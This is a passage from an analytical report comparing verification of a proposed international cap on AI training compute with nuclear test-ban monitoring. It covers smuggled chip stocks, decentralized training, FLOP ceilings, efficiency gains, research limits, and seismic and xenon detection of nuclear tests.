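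The other method multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The two methods broadly agree, but both depend on guesses, and the resale method borrows from an earlier study, CNAS (2025). For that study, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

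Customs records provide a check that does not rely on informants. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, though the indictments may already cover some of these chips. The IAEA similarly compares importers' and exporters' reports.

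These figures would be a problem from the first day of an agreement. To judge whether a Chinese register was complete, American officials would compare it with their own estimate of China's stock, made up of legal imports, Chinese production and smuggled chips. The smuggled part alone could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so a register that was short by half a million chips could look just as plausible as a complete one. The range is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 10,000 sets of 130, whereas the loss that inspectors could reliably detect at the plutonium plant in the earlier example was about 30 significant quantities.

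Sales records could make a false register look better than an honest one. NVIDIA's books show the smuggled chips as sold to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere. If China declared only the chips it had bought legally, its imports would match American records. A truthful register would contain hundreds of thousands of extra chips and identify owners who had received them in breach of American law. An amnesty would make it less risky to declare them. The Chinese government may not have a full count, because selling the chips is legal in China and some of the trade is small. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. An order of that size is enough for a forbidden run in 90 days, and a cluster that small is hard to find.

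China would have the same problem in judging an American register. If the American share of recent supply applies to the whole stock, the United States has perhaps 32 million H100-equivalents. A 1 percent gap in the register would be 320,000 H100-equivalents, and Chinese officials would be checking the register largely against the books of American companies.

An error in the opening inventory carries into every later balance, so the records can be perfect for years while undeclared stock stays hidden. Fixing such an error takes unusual cooperation. In 1993 South Africa, which had already dismantled its bombs and wanted the inspectors to succeed, opened its former weapons programme to the IAEA. Inspectors were able to compare its declared uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plant, and they concluded that the figures were consistent. With chips, the error matters less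 over time, because most of those smuggled by 2025 will probably be useless or obsolete in the 2030s.

### Training spread over many small sites

Clusters below the threshold of 16 chips would matter more if owners could combine them over the internet, since nine sites with 15 H100s each have as much computing power as the set of 130. The MIRI draft treats such a network as a single cluster, so an undeclared network would be illegal, but it would be hard to find.

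Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how engineers cope with slow internet connections by letting each site work alone for longer and compressing the data the sites exchange. This usually makes the model somewhat worse, more so as the number of sites grows. In one set of experiments, spreading the work over eight sites had the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that ten thousand sites would need six times the computation of a single data centre.

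The size of these runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. The largest known run produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. Its developers say the run was substantially larger than any earlier one over globally distributed computers. If it used about a trillion words and word fragments of text, as a smaller run of this kind did, it took around 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

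That is far smaller than the leading companies' runs, but close to half of the MIRI ceiling. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest active network, which was training this model, achieved about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. Epoch AI does not expect such networks to catch up with the leading companies this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips, but they could exceed a low ceiling without catching up.

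Volunteers do not need AI chips to train a model. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token of training text, this took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring.

Both runs were open to anyone, so inspectors could have joined them. A government that wanted secrecy would have to own the sites or trust the people who ran them, and the sites would still have to exchange data regularly. These signs would give intelligence agencies something to look for, but far less than a building with its own substation would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

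The problem is more urgent under a lower ceiling. At its 2025 speed, the network that trained Covenant-72B would need about 35 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors could reasonably concentrate on large data centres. Under the MIRI limit, they would already have to worry about small ones too.

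## Setting a ceiling on activity

The lower the ceiling on AI training, the smaller the sites that inspectors have to find. Nuclear negotiators agreed to ban tests in certain places in 1963, tests above a certain size in 1974, and all tests in 1996. Most AI proposals use a size limit, the kind that caused the longest dispute over measurement in nuclear testing.

### Place, size or everything

The 1963 treaty was mainly a response to fallout. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in children's teeth. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50,000 kilotons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Tests in the air were also easy to detect because their debris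 drifted across borders. The treaty left underground tests legal because the parties could not agree on how to check for them. It reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Countries have carried out about 1,500 tests underground, nearly three times as many as in the atmosphere.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev settled for it because they needed a success from their summit and could not agree on limits for long-range missiles. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had suggested 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Overnight the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and the Americans raised their figure before the Soviet side had answered. Foreign seismic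 stations could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that 150 was chosen because it would interfere least with American weapons work. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could use a remote Arctic island.

The limit did not apply until the end of March 1976, and the United States used the time before then to test designs with yields roughly two to seven times the limit, including warheads for its next generation of missiles. A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals, so that nobody could disguise a weapon test as engineering. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two countries also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, a provision officials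 called the "whoops" clause.

Negotiators of the 1996 treaty first considered a very low threshold instead of zero. France wanted to allow experiments of up to a few hundred tonnes of TNT equivalent, Russia about ten tonnes and the United States about two kilograms. Countries without nuclear weapons objected that any allowance would help the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons. In August 1995 France and the United States both backed a limit of zero. A total ban is simpler to apply, because inspectors only have to establish that an explosion was nuclear, not how big it was. But no monitoring network can detect explosions of every size. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, argued that a total ban could still be acceptable if its benefits outweighed the importance of any tiny tests that went undetected.

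A total ban on AI training would be much more disruptive than a total ban on nuclear tests. Banks train models to spot fraud, hospitals train them to read scans, and students train small ones for coursework. The MIRI draft therefore limits the size of training runs, which, like the size of nuclear tests, is difficult to measure.

### From a tremor to a yield

Nobody outside the testing country can measure the yield of an underground explosion directly. Seismologists measure how much the ground moves thousands of kilometres away and convert this into kilotons. They usually use P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth and arrive first. They take the height of the largest wave in the first few seconds, correct for distance and average the results from many stations. This gives the explosion's magnitude, which is on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times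 as high.

For the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, a typical conversion formula is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. An explosion of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1. Seismologists can work out the two constants only by recording explosions whose yields they know. In the 1970s American analysts had known yields from Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, but almost none from the Soviet Union.

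The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy of P waves. Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, by about 0.35 units. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without correcting for this would multiply the yield by

10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9,

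so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. Separate formulas for the two sites, quoted in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), give a similar answer of about 420.

The US government had reason to expect this error. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

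### The accusations of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately and Moscow rejected the complaint. The next year the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data supported. They wanted to be sure they never underestimated a Soviet test, which made legal tests more likely to look like violations.

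*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the government chose a correction of 0.2 magnitude units, although the measured difference between Nevada and the Kazakh site is about 0.45. Evernden and Marsh checked the larger figure with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface and largely avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada. Yield estimates from Rayleigh waves matched those from body waves only when the larger correction was used. If the true difference was between 0.35 and 0.45, a correction of 0.2 would have made a 150-kiloton test look like one of 240 to 320 kilotons.

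From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited Soviet violations as fact and as a lesson about signing agreements without strict verification. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that only about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit, and the same method put about as many American tests above it. Some estimates will always be too high, and if every test were exactly 150 kilotons, about half would appear to exceed the limit.

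Defence officials also misdescribed the remaining uncertainty. Seismologists said their method was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300, as if the Soviet Union could cheat within that range. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of appearing to be 600 or more. A government cannot choose the direction of a random error, and each additional illegal test makes discovery more likely. The difference in rock, by contrast, pushed every estimate in the same direction, so averaging more measurements could not remove it.

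Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a total test ban in Washington exaggerated the problem to delay it. They were not neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a ban, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. Some doubt remained about the largest tests. Even with their larger correction, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five biggest Soviet tests in Kazakhstan since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought small errors in the formula or differences in local rock could explain the excess.

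### What the joint experiment measured

The simplest remedy was to explode a bomb of known yield at each site and measure the seismic magnitude. The 1974 treaty provided for exchanging such data only after ratification, but senators were reluctant to ratify it because they thought the yield estimates were too uncertain. The two countries did not exchange the data until 1988.

The Reagan administration preferred to measure the size of explosions on site, using a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the engineers calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams tried their methods on one test in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan.

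The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans. Their cables measured 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit, while the Soviet team's distant seismic stations measured 140. The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it probably was, since CORRTEX has an uncertainty of about 30 percent. A one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. One test could not settle which method was better, but it undermined the claim that only the cable could be trusted. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that seismic estimates could be about as accurate as CORRTEX after calibration at the Soviet site.

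The US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, after the two governments added detailed rules for measuring yields. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later.

### The ceilings in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty as a precedent for Article IV of their draft, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires monitoring above 10²² and limits further training of older models to 10²³. The limit on further training is lower than the ban's threshold because older models start with a large advantage. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using the published models, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop major modifications.

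For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all the code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, so either country could block it. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

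The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. Unless the United States or China vetoed the exception, these activities could exceed even the 10²⁴ limit under supervision, or get routine approval below it. The exceptions would preserve some of the benefits of AI, but they would also require the body to judge whether particular projects are safe, which a numerical limit was supposed to avoid. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions had less of this problem because it held civilian explosions to the same 150-kiloton limit as weapons tests.

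Scher and colleagues favor numbers partly because they prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Under the 1974 treaty, nobody disputed what 150 kilotons meant, but the two governments argued for more than a decade about whether particular tests had exceeded it. The same could happen with FLOP. A foreign analyst who knew how many chips DeepSeek had used and for how long, but assumed they ran at half their peak speed, would have overestimated the V3 run about threefold. Using the Nevada formula in Kazakhstan produced an error of about the same size, and the remedy is similar. Inspectors would need records from real runs to learn how efficiently a developer uses its chips.

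The draft defines FLOP as the number of operations performed or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to less precise numbers.

The 1974 limit is a weaker precedent for the severity of MIRI's ceiling. The United States chose a limit that its weapons designers could accept, and they had nearly two years to test larger bombs before it took effect. MIRI's ceiling is lower than the computation used for several models that were already on the market when it was written. As precedents for a ceiling this strict, Scher and colleagues rely on agreements that forced countries to give up weapons, such as the Washington Naval Treaty and START I. The delay after 1974 is still a useful warning. If governments announced a training limit long before it took effect, companies would have a strong reason to start their largest runs immediately,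 and the agreement would leave them free to use the results.

### What a FLOP count measures

A warhead's yield is closely related to the harm it can do, and a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy today as it did in 1974. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, but the ability that a given amount of computation produces keeps changing. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

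Better training methods and data cause the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore produce a model that would have taken 3³ × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The table shows how this trend would affect the MIRI ceiling if it continued. The last column gives the number of H100s needed to reach the adjusted ceiling in 90 days.

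| Years after the agreement | FLOP that a 10²⁴ run would have been worth at the start | Ceiling needed to keep ability constant | H100s for a 90-day run at that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 130 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 43 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 5 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 |

If the significant quantity of plutonium had fallen at the same rate, 8 kilograms would have become 300 grams after three years. Bomb designers have learned to use less plutonium, but physics limits how little they can use. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI training, and Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do.

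The ceiling is probably already less restrictive than when it was chosen. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for progress. If training efficiency has kept improving at the same rate, a run of that size in December 2026 can achieve what would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, which is as much as DeepSeek-R1 took.

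The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies a gain of 6-fold to 150-fold over three years. In late 2025 Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT questioned how well the figure applies to small models. They could trace less than a hundredfold of the estimated 22,000-fold gain to innovations that worked in small training runs. They attributed most of the rest to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the run. If they are right, a low ceiling might hold for longer than the table suggests.

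Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another jump of that size could make a safe ceiling unsafe before officials noticed.

The nuclear limit also became less effective over time, though more slowly. Designers learned to predict the performance of large warheads from smaller tests, and more accurate missiles reduced the need for very large warheads. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the test limit in steps as monitoring improved. Governments would have to lower an AI computing limit regularly just to keep it as strict as it was at first. Baker also recommends updating any computing threshold as training becomes more efficient.

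The MIRI draft includes a way to measure the change. Models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would undergo evaluations, which would show how much ability a given amount of computation was producing, much as a calibration explosion shows how much shaking a kiloton produces. But this would work only for methods that developers declared. If a secret project had a better method, monitors could not reliably infer its models' ability from the computation used, just as they could not reliably infer an explosion's yield from the shaking at a site whose rock nobody had studied.

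### Ability gained after the main run

The largest part of a language model's training is usually pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. In 2024 and 2025 companies began to get large improvements from reinforcement learning after pre-training. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into R1, roughly 5 percent of what it had used to train V3. The score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 39 percent to 80 percent. A step like this would count for little against a limit on total FLOP, though it can change a model's usefulness more than many times as much pre-training.

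The separate limit for older models addresses this problem. If the chips ran as fast as they did for V3, the work on R1 would have taken about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the draft allows. Scher and colleagues' rounded totals for the two models imply an even larger figure. But with a threefold gain in efficiency, the same improvement could fit under the limit within a year.

Developers can also improve results without any training, by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76 percent of the puzzles in a reasoning test with a modest amount of computing and 88 percent with 172 times as much. The weights were the same both times, so a limit on training would not have counted the extra computing. Among the proposals compared earlier, only Aguirre's also limits how fast anyone may run a model. Scher and colleagues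 accept that the shift towards running models for longer is an early sign that their approach could become less effective, and they expect the approach to work only if governments adopt it soon.

### Limiting research

Efficiency gains would undo any fixed ceiling, so the MIRI draft tries to slow them. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on training methods that would evade monitoring. It also restricts research on faster AI chips and better ways to manufacture them, since more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited. Less dangerous work could continue under monitoring, and research on specific uses such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

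Article IX relies mainly on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that a few hundred of them are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for former Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. The approved list of training methods would also help, because a declared run that used an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

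Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. The table shows why. If efficiency kept improving and officials lowered the ceiling to match, they would have to monitor individual chips within about five years, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

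The longer an agreement has to last, the more it needs research limits. A three-month pause, like the one in *The Scramble*, would lose only about 30 percent to efficiency gains, which a slightly lower ceiling could offset. Over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, no fixed ceiling could remain effective if efficiency kept improving at its current rate.

One objection is that nobody can reliably separate research on specific uses from research on general ability. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer mainly tested it on translation, so an official applying Article VIII at the time might well have classed the work as a harmless application. Safety work is also hard to separate from research on general ability. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method of training models on human judgements, which later made chatbots much more useful and popular. Strict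 limits could therefore block the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for, while loose limits could allow another advance as important as the transformer.

The legal precedents are also weaker than the draft suggests. The draft cites the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government used that rule to try to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The draft also cites export controls on encryption, which the United States treated as a weapon until 1996. Those controls slowed the commercial use of encryption but did not contain the technology, and a strong encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 soon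 spread around the world.

A secret AI research group would need far fewer people and much less equipment than a secret enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large effort, but concede that work on new approaches to AI might involve only a few people with ordinary computers. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They reply that uncontrolled development would put far more power in the hands of the few people who controlled the first superintelligence. Only people who think superintelligence is near and dangerous will find this persuasive, but the restrictions would apply to everyone.

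The plan to watch a few thousand experts also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems take over much of it, as the companies behind *Pacing the Frontier* expect, interviews and employment records would be little help in judging how fast training methods were improving. A company could comply with every limit on training and still have its existing models search for ways to do the next run with less computing power.

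## Detecting a nuclear explosion from a distance

To check the 150-kiloton limit, seismologists had to estimate the size of explosions that everyone knew were nuclear. The 1996 ban on all tests is harder to check because they have to distinguish a nuclear explosion, possibly hundreds of times smaller, from daily earthquakes and mine blasts. They do this with the International Monitoring System (IMS), which the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna.

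### Four kinds of sensor

The treaty specifies 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Its negotiators spread the sites across the globe instead of placing them around particular suspect countries, which made the network easier for everyone to accept. They included four monitoring technologies because a state could test underground, under water or in the air. The table shows the planned numbers alongside the counts at the end of 2025 from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Certified stations have passed the organisation's technical checks.

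| Type | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at half the sites, radioactive gas | 80 | 73 |
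| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

Eleven stations are enough for the oceans because sound can travel thousands of kilometres through deep water with little loss. Radionuclide stations draw air through a filter and measure the radiation from what it traps. They are slower than the others because the wind has to carry radioactive material to them, but only they can show directly that an explosion was nuclear.

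### From a signal to a location

A good seismic station may record hundreds of signals a day. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that earthquake catalogues list more than 600 events daily and that mines use several million tonnes of explosives a year. The CTBTO's computers first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event.

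Analysts then find the location from the arrival times. P waves travel at about 8 kilometres per second in the rock below the Earth's crust, and S waves, which shake the ground from side to side, travel at about 60 percent of that speed. At a station 1,000 kilometres away, the P wave arrives after about 125 seconds and the S wave after about 208. From the 83-second gap, analysts can calculate how far away the event was, but not its direction. They need distances from three stations to narrow the location to one place.

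A computer tries different places, depths and starting times until the predicted arrivals match the recorded ones as closely as possible. An error of one second in timing a P wave shifts the distance by about 8 kilometres, and waves travel faster through some rocks than others, so the computer can only narrow the location to an area. The treaty limits the area of an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle with a radius of 18 kilometres. By 2012 analysts could locate even small events in much of Europe and Asia to within an area of that size.

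### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts can rule out many seismic events as explosions by their depth, because nobody can put a bomb 10 kilometres underground. For the rest, they compare types of wave. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes stronger S waves and surface waves. If an explosion and a shallow earthquake produce P waves of the same size, the earthquake produces larger surface waves.

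Surface waves from small events disappear in the background noise, so analysts use stations within about 1,600 kilometres to compare the strength of high-frequency vibrations in the P and S waves. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) applies this method to North Korea's tests and the small earthquakes that followed them. The method is harder to use at such distances because the waves pass through the Earth's most varied layers, so seismologists have to study each region in advance. Frequent earthquakes in the Middle East once made monitoring difficult there, but they also supplied the data needed to study the region.

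Mine blasts also make strong P waves, but mining companies fire long rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, which breaks the rock better. Seismologists can recognise this pattern, so a single large blast looks suspicious even near a mine.

### How xenon shows that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) points out that a state could in theory pass off a small nuclear test as a chemical explosion if no radioactive gas escaped.

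The most useful gas is xenon, which is produced when uranium or plutonium splits. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so rock does not trap it chemically, and it can seep out through cracks for weeks or months. The network monitors four radioactive forms of xenon, with half-lives from about 9 hours to 12 days.

Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too. An explosion produces all the forms of xenon at once, while in a reactor they build up over weeks and the short-lived ones keep decaying, so the proportions differ. The proportions also change at a known rate after an explosion, which lets analysts estimate its date. Computer models of past winds then show where the gas could have come from. Still, a few times a year, a sample reaches the highest of the CTBTO's five alert levels because of another source, such as a reactor that makes medical isotopes.

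The CTBTO sends its members the data and a bulletin of located events, and they judge for themselves whether a country has broken the treaty. They can also use information from their own satellites, aircraft and seismic stations. The National Research Council considers the American system better than the IMS, but much of it is secret, which limits its use in diplomacy. All members receive the IMS data, so governments that distrust each other can argue from the same measurements.

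### The record in North Korea

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The first, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 kilometres away, picked up xenon that matched a release from the test site. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris nearer the site.

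Sixty-one stations recorded North Korea's second nuclear test, in May 2009, which had a yield of a few kilotons. Nobody reported any radioactive xenon from it. Governments still concluded that it was nuclear, because North Korea had announced it and a chemical explosion of that size would have required thousands of tonnes of explosives underground.

In February 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded North Korea's third test, which most estimates put between 6 and 16 kilotons. Radionuclide stations found nothing until April, 55 days after the explosion, when a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m. A Russian station at Ussuriysk found smaller amounts. By then, less than a thousandth of the xenon-133 from the explosion remained, compared with about 4 percent of the longer-lived xenon-131m. The ratio of the two was consistent with a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier.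 The CTBTO cautioned that a reactor could have produced the same mixture under certain conditions, but it knew of no such release. The gas may have escaped when workers opened a tunnel.

North Korea tested twice in 2016, at about 10 kilotons in January and between 10 and 25 in September. Its last test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, and most estimates of its yield are between 140 and 250 kilotons. The range is wide because analysts had no explosion of known yield at the site to calibrate against, the same problem they once had in Kazakhstan.

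### How small a test the network can detect

The National Research Council calculated how large a bomb would have to be for at least three primary stations to detect it 90 percent of the time. It assumed that the bomb was packed tightly in hard rock and that 38 primary stations were working, as in 2007.

| Region | Magnitude | Yield where rock transmits waves well | Yield where rock absorbs them |
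|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tonnes | 560 tonnes |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tonnes | 220 tonnes |

North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China have rock that transmits seismic waves well, while Iran and much of Turkey have rock that absorbs them. Underwater explosions are easier to detect, down to about one tonne. Stations closer to a suspected site can also detect smaller explosions. Regional networks can detect explosions of about 20 tonnes, and the limit around Russia's Arctic test site is 5 to 15 tonnes.

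These figures are for detecting and locating an event. Proving that such a small event was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or an inspection. The CTBTO is more cautious, saying the IMS can identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

Very small tests can fall below these thresholds, and so can larger ones if a state muffles them by exploding the bomb in a big underground cavity. Experts disagree about how much this matters.

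The National Research Council thinks the possibility of hiding small tests matters little. It estimates that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below a kiloton, even with full muffling, to have a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. New designs usually need several tests. If each has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all go unnoticed is 73 percent for three tests and 35 percent for ten. Russia and China are best able to hide tests, but they already have advanced weapons. A country without that experience would find it harder to hide a test, though it could still build a crude bomb without testing. The council knows of no benefit other countries could gain from hidden tests that would force the United States to resume its own, and it expects a general return to full-scale testing to create new dangers. The CTBTO's experts have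 likewise said they are confident of detecting any "militarily relevant" test.

Sceptics focus on what a state could learn from tests below the threshold. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* stresses that the network will not detect every test even when complete. The council itself says that Russia could use small hidden tests to develop new low-yield battlefield weapons. According to the summary of its findings in Xiaodon Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield bombs, and those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help to improve implosion designs and check compact weapons. The two sides therefore agree on most of the physics but disagree about whether modest improvements to an already large arsenal would change the balance between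 nuclear powers.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The network was about 90 percent complete at the end of 2025, with 293 stations and 14 laboratories certified. The total was still 307 in July 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). Another eight stations had been equipped but not certified, and work on 13 had not started. The only station certified in 2025 was an infrasound station in China. Much of the older equipment is near the end of its life, and the organisation's members have frozen its budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027.

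The treaty has been signed by 188 countries and ratified by 179, but it can take effect only when all 44 countries named in an annex have ratified it. The negotiators chose countries that took part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, so that no state able to build a bomb could stay outside. This gave each of the 44 a veto. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it.

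The sensor network works, and governments have paid for it for almost thirty years, even though the treaty is not in force and the on-site inspections it would allow are unavailable. This is a useful precedent for Baker's proposal that countries develop ways to verify AI limits before they agree on any.

The unofficial halt to testing has also come under strain. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, so it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. Russia threatened to resume testing too. A year later neither country had announced a nuclear explosion.

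### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had muffled its explosions to hide them. Another official later gave the magnitude of the June event as 2.75. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

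The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. After more questions, it said on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which the network can identify a test, and that these data alone were not enough to determine their cause. The coordinates the CTBTO published are about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are rough.

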